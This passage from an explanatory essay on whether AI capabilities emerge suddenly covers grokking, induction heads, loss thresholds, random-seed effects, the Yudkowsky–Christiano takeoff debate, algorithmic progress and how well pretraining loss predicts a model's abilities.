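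Because they knew the method, they could look for it earlier in training, and they found three phases. The network first memorised the examples. It then gradually built the trigonometric method while the memorised answers still interfered with it. Finally, weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last phase, after the network had already built the general method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, notes that the loss on unseen examples also changed sharply, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot explain the jump.

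Grokking thus gives both sides some support. The cause was gradual, and the right measurement could have revealed the change in advance. But Nanda and colleagues could devise that measurement only after analysing a network that had already made the jump. The choice of mathematical tool also matters, as modular multiplication shows. Networks grok this task too, and earlier researchers thought the resulting method was messy and hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had analysed it with a tool suited to addition, and that the right tool reveals a simple method: the network converts multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does with logarithms.

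It is uncertain how far grokking applies to large models. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tables, so the long delay results from particular training conditions. Language model developers also do not normally train on the same few thousand examples 10,000 times.

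### Induction heads: a jump in real language models

Language models show a similar change during ordinary pretraining. Nearly all are transformers, networks whose attention heads draw information from earlier tokens while processing the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned "Anna Kowalska" and "Anna" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Kowalska", even if the name never appeared in training.

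This takes two heads in different layers. In an earlier layer, one head marks each token with the token that came before it, so "Kowalska" is marked as following "Anna". In a later layer, the induction head finds a token marked as following the current one and copies it as its prediction for the next token. Neither head helps much with this task without the other.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form within a short window of training, during which the model also becomes better at using information from its prompt. The researchers found no scheduled change in the training procedure at that point that could have caused this shift, and small models trained on different data went through it too. But when a word reappears and is followed by something different from last time, the model predicts worse than it did before the shift.

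*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a smaller experiment in which the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. Schaeffer doubted cases like this, in which two parts together do something that neither does alone and the jump is visible on a smooth measure, here the loss.

An abrupt change can still follow a rule. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the training of a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the much larger space of possible weights (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*). In experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The time until it appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Nobody has derived a comparable formula for an ability such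 as writing working software.

Induction heads appear suddenly during training, but the argument about emergence was originally about model size. Depth is one way to connect the two. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Changing the metric does not remove this limit, but the task is artificial, and developers who know how many steps a task requires could in principle calculate the limit beforehand.

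### Abilities that depend on loss

Size is a poor guide to ability partly because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a large one trained on less. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

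On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems), every model scored at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2. The shared threshold is striking because the four tests are so different and span two languages.

Du and colleagues also repeated the analysis of the exam questions with smoother measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which likewise did not move until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, the measure that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. For a question with four options it is

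(1 − p₁)² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²,

where p₁ is the probability given to the correct option and the others are the probabilities given to the wrong ones. A lower score is better. A model that knows nothing can do no better than 25 per cent for each option, which scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores did improve, but only towards 0.75. They were becoming less confident in wrong answers without knowing any more of the right ones. A smooth curve can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to have an ability, just as an all-or-nothing rule can exaggerate it.

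The researchers found that scores stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2, then climbed gradually. The flat scores gave no hint that a rise was coming, so the ability was hard to predict, but it did not appear suddenly, and there was time to watch the rise once it had started. The 2.2 threshold does not apply to other developers' models, and it is not comparable with the losses that OpenAI reports for its own code. Du and colleagues also warned that lower losses might bring no further thresholds.

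### The same model can succeed or fail by chance

A network starts training with random weights. A number called the random seed determines these weights and usually also the order of the training examples. Developers of large models normally train only one model of each size, so they cannot tell whether a difference between two models comes from their size or their seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on long addition, using 200 random seeds at each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, networks that differed only in their seeds split into a group that handled the longer sums well and a group that failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Results for some individual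 seeds also jumped, while results for others rose steadily.

A single series of models could mislead its developers about whether an ability appears suddenly. Suppose the chance of acquiring an ability is 10 per cent at the smallest of five sizes, and 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at the next four. A developer who trains one model of each size will see the first success at the second size 27 per cent of the time, at the third 32 per cent and at the fourth 22 per cent. Each time, the ability will seem to appear at a threshold, although its probability rises steadily with size. Even someone who knew the odds could not predict which model would succeed first.

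The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the pass mark with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. They argue that this counts against the "mirage" account, because a network either had the ability or clearly lacked it. They argue that it also counts against the original account, because the size at which an ability appeared was often not the size that made it possible. They found some minimum sizes, since no network with only one layer could handle the longer sums, however wide it was. But these minimums were well below the sizes at which most networks succeeded.

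Testing this by training large models many times would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of already trained language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued the training from 80 seeds. The training text was mostly news, with some exam questions from MMLU. When these questions made up 10 per cent of the text, the models with half a billion weights split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, and the other scored 25 per cent or more. All 80 models with 1.5 billion weights succeeded. Much of what looks like emergence on MMLU may therefore be a model learning the format of the test, which is much less alarming than suddenly gaining knowledge of 57 subjects. This does not explain the results on word problems in Du and colleagues'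 study, because those problems are not multiple-choice.

The experiment is also evidence that loss does not fully determine ability. Across the 80 seeds, the models' training losses formed one smooth cluster, but their results on the exam questions formed two. Du and colleagues would not have seen this because they compared models of different sizes, not repeated runs of the same model. Both findings can be true if luck matters most when a model is barely able to learn something.

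### Why some abilities come all at once

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues connected the random seeds to the mechanism behind induction heads in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights did, but at different points in training, and larger models usually learned it earlier. In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies, an interval of less than 1 per cent of training.

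At the same moment, several attention heads switched from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues then forced 16 heads in the copy from just before the jump to attend to the tokens they would attend to just after it. This alone produced most of the improvement. The earlier copy already had nearly everything else the task required.

A second experiment suggests why there was so little visible progress beforehand. The researchers trained small transformers to read 16 random binary digits and produce 16 more. Each output digit depended on three of the input digits, and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1s and 0 otherwise. There are 560 possible sets of three for each output. A network that has found two of the right digits still predicts no better than a coin toss, because the third can reverse the answer. Its predictions therefore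 don't improve until it has found all three, when they become right every time. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time the network learned one output. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right digits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

Giving the network more attention heads also made it learn faster. This may be because more heads search in parallel, which would help explain why larger models acquire such abilities sooner and more reliably. The language models in the study were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million weights. Larger models might learn easy abilities in every training run, while chance might still determine whether they learn the hardest ones they are able to learn. Nobody has tested this by training a leading model from dozens of random seeds.

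### From single skills to general ability

A model's individual skills can change suddenly even if its overall performance follows the smooth curve that scaling laws describe. If its overall score is the average of 1,000 skills, and each jumps from nothing to perfect at a different time, each jump raises the score by only 0.1 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do very well on some difficult tasks and fail on easier ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. One would expect this if models gain skills separately.

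A large jump in general ability would require many skills to appear together, or one skill that many others depend on. Induction heads are a modest example of the second case, because they help a model use whatever is in its prompt. But they form early in training and in small models, so finding them in the next large model would not be a surprise. Step-by-step reasoning is a stronger candidate. Wei and colleagues collected results in which asking a model to write out its steps helped only models with more than about 60 billion weights, improving their performance on several kinds of problem.

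Bengio and colleagues conclude that the overall pace of progress up to 2030 is hard to predict and could plausibly slow, stay the same or accelerate dramatically. They also find that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining. Most of the experiments on emergence vary a model's size, pretraining data or random seed, so they are weaker evidence about gains from new ways of training or using a model.

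## Can a single research idea raise AI capabilities all at once?

As a model grows, it tends to gain skills one at a time. A new way of building or training AI might improve most of them at once, just as nuclear fission made explosives more powerful than any refinement of TNT could have. Since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, people have argued about whether AI research will produce such an idea. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention helps people make the next. Paul Christiano later defended the gradual view.

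An idea can have a large effect at once only if everything else it needs is already in place. An overhang is a stock of such resources, especially computer chips, that people have but cannot yet fully use. Suppose a new method achieves the same result as the old one with a thousandth of the computing power. A company whose data centre could handle one training run with the old method could now do a thousand with the new one, or one that was a thousand times larger, without buying more chips.

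### A brain-like method that nobody has found

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, describes a breakthrough that would exploit an overhang of this kind. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive to superhuman AI. The essay's subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to the small team and small computer that might cause such a rise.

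Byrnes believes that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that companies make up for this with enormous computing power and engineering. Byrnes's evidence is the human brain, whose outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units, which Byrnes takes to be running one general learning procedure. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, so the procedure cannot be very complicated. Yet humans worked out farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, though these had little to do with survival on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex makes this possible, despite decades of research. On this view, a far better learning method exists in nature and is still missing from AI. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, adds that Byrnes has in mind a form of actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one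 part of a system chooses actions and another learns to judge how well things are going.

Once the new method does anything that looks like general intelligence, Byrnes expects it to need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to become superhuman in essentially every field. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models lead the way, allows millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects the step to take two years or less, and does not rule out that it could happen within a single training run. He thinks training might take one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for language models in 2022.

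Byrnes attributes the lack of warning to how such a system would learn. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, Byrnes argues, naturally limits them to what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far beyond that. Until the brain-like system reached that level, language models would do everything better, so few people would pay attention to it. Its developers would also have little reason to sell early versions, because they would not need the money for chips. Once it reached that level, even without the AI improving itself, the developers could make it bigger and faster, run many copies that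 share what they learn, and consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers whenever they got stuck.

The cortex shows that an efficient general learning procedure is possible, but not that a half-understood version would be nearly useless, which the scenario also requires. Byrnes acknowledges that the estimate of computing power rests largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes. The case for a ceiling on language models also looks weaker than it did in 2025, now that OpenAI's models have solved open problems in mathematics.

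Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why a simple idea might stay hidden. This conjecture about prime numbers dates from 1859, and when he wrote, no one had proved it despite a million-dollar prize. The example supports his point that important ideas can be hard to find. But his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a software library, now looks wrong.

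### The difference between apes and humans

Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden breakthrough also starts from biology, but it does not depend on a particular theory of the brain. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, which is too little time for natural selection to have added very many genes. Yet only humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10 per cent of the effect on the world. He concludes that a small addition to an already complicated mind can produce a huge range of new abilities, and that AI researchers could stumble on a similar addition.

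Christiano replies that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability, so chimpanzees could have remained bad at research even if making them good at it had been easy. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning and will add general abilities as soon as they can, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a real one. In the history of technology, too, the features that change abruptly are often the ones nobody was trying to improve.

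Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's answer misses the point. He argues that evolution produced a small change with enormous consequences, whatever it was selecting for, so such changes exist. Developers' better motives do not guarantee that they will find a series of smaller improvements leading up to one. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo also set out to criticise Christiano's answer, but he stressed how speculative the whole argument is and said that it had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast change.

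The comparison probably overstates what the change in the brain achieved. Humans had essentially modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, let alone built a reactor, and most of the visible gap comes from knowledge people accumulated and passed on. Yudkowsky acknowledges that humans needed some added mental tools, such as writing and science. An AI system could learn these much faster than early humans did because its training data already contains them. But current language models have that advantage too, so a new idea would have less to add.

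### Why a worse version usually comes first

Christiano's main argument is that somebody usually builds a poor version of an invention before a good one, because it is easier, and that a poor version of an extremely powerful AI would still have almost as large an effect as the finished product. There is also a financial incentive to build the weaker version first. Anyone who could raise a given sum to build an AI capable of taking over the world could have raised half as much six months earlier, built one that merely transformed the world, and earned a fortune in the meantime. Christiano therefore expects the world to change dramatically before superhuman AI arrives. Specifically, he predicts that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3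 per cent now.

Yudkowsky doubts both steps. He grants that one can always find a precursor afterwards, but it may lack the part that matters. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The first nuclear reactor did have an almost-working predecessor, but only about an hour earlier. The mathematics of a chain reaction explains why. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, then after n rounds their number is multiplied by kⁿ. After ten thousand rounds, about 0.005 per cent of the original number remain if k is 0.999, but there are about 22,000 times the original number if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky also expects laws and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI systems from affecting the economy much, so the absence of an economic boom would not reassure him.

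Christiano accepts that thresholds like this exist and calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule, but he asks why AI should have such a threshold. He writes that he would be fairly persuaded if the arguments for a sudden leap in AI were anywhere near as strong as those for nuclear weapons.

They also disagree about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky points out that it added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overestimates the break. Before DeepMind, individual programmers and small groups had worked on Go, and then a large company brought a big team and a lot of hardware to it. Christiano guesses that the jump would mostly disappear if playing strength were plotted against spending, though he admits he does not know the details. He sees AlphaGo as an example of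 what happens when a neglected problem gets a lot of money, and he thinks general AI is no longer neglected.

The weakness of that answer is that people can redraw a field's boundaries after the event. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, but plenty were working on balloons and airships, so whether flight was a crowded field depends on whether they are included. Similarly, spending on language models may do little to smooth out progress on a quite different learning method.

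Byrnes admits that such breakthroughs are rare for technologies with a lot of money at stake. His counterexamples include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He replies to the argument about worse versions by saying that gradual progress needs a bottleneck, some slow-to-supply ingredient that keeps the new method below superhuman level for years while still letting it do impressive things. He cannot think of one. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* answered that much of Christiano's case applies to any kind of AI, not only to language models, and that Byrnes had not dealt with it convincingly. The commenter has a point, since engineers often discover a bottleneck only when they run into it.

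Events since the two men debated in 2021 mostly favour Christiano. They discussed Codex, OpenAI's new system for writing code. Yudkowsky thought it had arrived suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it almost useless and expected a series of slightly better assistants that would make programming much faster long before any catastrophe. Coding tools have since followed roughly that path, although users can still experience a small improvement as a leap, as Simon Willison did with the models of late 2025. This is little evidence for or against Byrnes's scenario, because he also expects language models to improve steadily and thinks the leap will come from elsewhere.

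Neither Yudkowsky nor Byrnes is describing an accident. Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to come from a project that is deliberately trying to build general AI, because he thinks such a system is easier to build on purpose than by chance. The leap would be large and would surprise almost everyone outside the project.

### The transformer

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is probably the best candidate for a single idea that transformed modern AI. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which processed a text one token at a time and carried forward a compressed summary of what came before. A transformer's attention heads access earlier tokens directly, and during training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once.

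Researchers measure the value of such ideas by how much computing power they save. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly two to 22 months. Over the whole period, this adds up to a saving of about 22,000-fold. Byrnes compares this estimate with two others in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which imply halving times of 6 and 7.5 months. An average like this could come from hundreds of small improvements or from a few big ones.

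Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most changes, such as a different way of marking the position of each word, saved less than half the computing power. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

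Most of the missing gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformers' loss fell more steeply as computing power C increased. If we subtract the part of the loss that no model can remove, the two curves are approximately

LSTM loss = a × C^(−α) and transformer loss = b × C^(−β), with β greater than α.

Setting the two losses equal shows how much computing power the transformer saves:

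saving = constant × C^(1 − α/β).

Because β is greater than α, the exponent is positive and the saving grows with computing power. The saving was 7.9-fold at a high loss that small models can reach and 29-fold at a lower loss. The researchers estimated it at about 77-fold for the computing budgets of 2017. The advantage of modern transformers over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year just because developers use 4.1 times as much computing power each year. This means the advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power.

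By 2023, a few changes accounted for nearly all the progress that the researchers could explain. Because gains multiply, each share below is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Saving at 2023 computing budgets | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
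| All the other changes studied | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

These figures are extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million weights to models trained with far more computation than the researchers used. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them at large scale as they have spent on transformers. The total is still smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of about 6.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that what people call algorithmic progress includes improvements in data, so better training data may explain part of the difference.

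Even so, the result partly supports Yudkowsky's side, because one idea accounted for much of the progress, which the smooth average had hidden. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a 60-fold reduction in the compute needed, which equals about four years of progress at one halving every eight months. But that rate includes the transformer itself. The remaining gains amount to one halving every 14 or 15 months, and at that rate the transformer equals about seven years of progress. Seven years is a very long time in AI, but AI Impacts would not have counted either figure as a substantial discontinuity, since it required ten years.

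But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did not arrive all at once. It kept growing for years as companies bought more chips. Google had published the design, so competitors could build on it. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, lists the landmarks on the way to present language models and dates chatbots to 2022, five years after the transformer. Anyone who understood in 2017 what the transformer would become had plenty of time to prepare.

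Hardly anyone understood it, partly because an idea whose benefits grow with scale looks modest in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods even do worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones. Such a method could cause a surprise if it were published and neglected until a company with enough chips tried it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the dependence on scale as weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones.

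A breakthrough like this would come from a large data centre, not a basement. Byrnes accepts that language models have needed a lot of data and computing power to benefit from better methods, but argues that brain-like AI would not. The history of the transformer therefore neither refutes nor supports his scenario.

More recent savings have often come from several improvements at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used almost 31 million, on more powerful chips, for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to a combination of changes, including a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, and notes that the most useful ones work best at scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculated that from 2023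 to 2025 the computing power needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, counting post-training. A commenter objected that this estimate depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used sheer computing power to make up for inefficient methods. For the same reason, the comparison with Llama may make DeepSeek's savings look larger than they were.

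### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. It used an existing kind of network but was trained in a new way. If this was a sudden breakthrough, there should be a break in the trend of AI capabilities.

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves that might describe the growth of AI capabilities, fitting each to four measures. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The others included a quadratic, an exponential and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Because a more flexible curve always fits past data more closely, Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added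 the next result and repeated the process.

The pair of lines did best on three of the measures: Epoch AI's general index, its mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, the index of unusual machine-learning tasks, a single straight line did best. But that index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would be easy to miss.

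Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the other three measures nearly as well as the pair of lines. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but they are weaker evidence that it jumped. The timing of the change is also uncertain. When one analyst fitted METR's results with two lines joined at a bend, the bend usually fell in the first half of 2024, before o1-preview came out. Several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster line. In those months, developers were also using more reinforcement learning in post-training and letting models use more computing power on each answer, and Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the long chains of thought.

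Epoch AI put a number on the faster trend but not on the initial jump. Another estimate makes a rough conversion possible. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg found in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computing power. At one halving every eight months, better algorithms alone would have taken about 27 months to deliver that:

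months = 8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27.

But models were also improving because developers were using more computing power. A 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms and a 4.1-fold gain from more computing power multiply to about 11.6-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about 11 months. The ends of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval give a range of 5 to 15 months. So the jump was probably worth about a year of ordinary progress. This conversion is crude, because reasoning models cost more to run and their advantage varies widely between tasks. The algorithmic rate also comes from tests of text prediction, and one of the researchers behind it told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that their method does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

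The faster trend soon mattered more than the jump. A model line improving at twice the old rate gains an extra 11 months of progress in 11 months, and one improving at three times the old rate gains the same amount in less than six months. Someone who noticed the jump but expected the old rate to resume would have been badly wrong within a year.

Christiano's side can fairly cite reasoning models as a case where a worse version came first. For more than two years before o1-preview came out, anyone could use the cruder method of prompting a model to write out its steps. The finished version gave its developer a lead of months rather than decades.

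Yudkowsky's side can answer that the crude version gave little indication of what was coming. Prompting raised scores on certain problems, but only training doubled or tripled the rate of progress. Most people did not expect that change, even after two years of access to the central idea. Both descriptions are accurate, because Christiano is arguing about the size of the jumps and whether a precursor exists, while Yudkowsky is arguing about whether anyone can tell from the precursor what will follow.

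The gains may also have been narrower than the breakthrough in general intelligence that both sides have in mind. Progress sped up in programming and mathematics, but Epoch AI warns that it may not have done so on tasks whose answers a computer cannot easily check.

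## Can developers tell in advance what a new model will be able to do?

Developers planning a large training run can use scaling laws to predict the finished model's loss fairly well. They have a much worse record of predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do. Reasoning models are one example, since two years of prompting models to write out their steps gave little idea of how much it would help to train them to do so.

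### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI tried both kinds of forecast for GPT-4 and described them in its technical report on the model in 2023. To predict the loss, it trained a series of much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

loss = a × C^(−b) + c,

where C is the computing power that goes into training, a and b are positive constants, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. None of the small models took more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made its prediction soon after the main run began, and the final loss matched it closely.

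The company also predicted one ability, writing short Python programs. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, using the average logarithm of their success rates on problems from a benchmark called HumanEval. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts and one that solves it once in 50 would both seem to fail an ordinary test, but the logarithms of their success rates clearly differ, so researchers can see improvement and extrapolate from it. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

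This method needs small models that occasionally succeed, and it assumes that the trend will continue. On a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when the gambler made it, regardless of the outcome. Scores on this task had been falling as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave the task as an example of an ability that was still hard to predict.

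A model's average score across many tasks is easier to forecast than its performance on a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated results to models with ten times as much computing power. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and by about 18 for individual tasks. But safety depends mostly on individual abilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network.

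Developers can forecast the loss of a bigger version of their present model, but not the loss they will reach in two years with methods they have not yet invented. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI has published for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Nine months at the new rate put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. One reader, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the faster fall to delayed increases in scale and two years of accumulated research.

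### Abilities at each level of loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki matched the losses of OpenAI's models to their abilities, from fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99 to solving a series of open problems at about 0.76. The curve leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky said, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the scale. Pachocki did not name an ability either in his forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI had an internal model with a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, the company would enter the 0.68 to 0.70 range around February 2027 and leave it around the end of March.

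A model's loss is hard to translate into abilities partly because nobody knows the floor, the constant c in the formula. When the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.68, the model has eliminated half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence, so a developer watching the curve could mistake the most important gains for fading progress.

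### Doubts about the curve

Some critics question whether the curve has the right shape. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A passage with a total prediction error of 910 has a loss of 0.91 if the tokenizer cuts it into 1,000 tokens, but 1.01 if it cuts it into 900. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. An uncorrected switch could hide some of the progress up to 2024, but it could not have caused the steep fall in 2026.

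The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve results from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The test set also consists of the company's own code, and newer models might have trained on more code like it.

The figures Anthropic published in December 2026 are a useful check because they come from different models and test data. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model that November. These losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but the rate at which they fell is informative. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year until April 2026 and by about 0.04 a year after that. The acceleration therefore seems real, although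 Anthropic's rate only doubled, a much smaller change than OpenAI's sevenfold one.

Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, using OpenAI's tokenizer, with permission, and reports a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving both models the same post-training and comparing their abilities would show how well loss predicts ability across companies. For developers who use other tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the total error by the number of bytes in the text instead of tokens.

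### Is lower loss the cause?

Even an accurate curve would not prove that lower loss produced the new abilities. Mowshowitz points out that nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so loss will correlate with mathematical ability whatever the cause. The model that began solving open problems may also have had different post-training from earlier models, not just lower loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The problem is clear when OpenAI's losses are set beside scores on Anthropic's general capability index, both as 机器之心 reports them:

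| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked those two in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 was also a less familiar kind of surprise, a much larger model that many people found disappointing. A data analyst at Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

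A less accurate model can also have a lower loss for a purely mathematical reason, which *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examines. For example, one model might answer 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and always give its answer a probability of 99.9 per cent, for a loss of about 0.35. Another might answer 90 per cent correctly and always give its answer a probability of 90 per cent, for a loss of about 0.33. The second model has the lower loss, despite being less accurate, because the formula adds a large penalty for confident mistakes.

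Loss is still useful. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 came with a very large rise in the index, and no later model in the table with a loss near 0.9 approached GPT-6.2 Astra. Loss probably indicates how much ability post-training could draw out, but it is a poor guide to which abilities developers will succeed in drawing out, or when.

### Claude Mythos Preview

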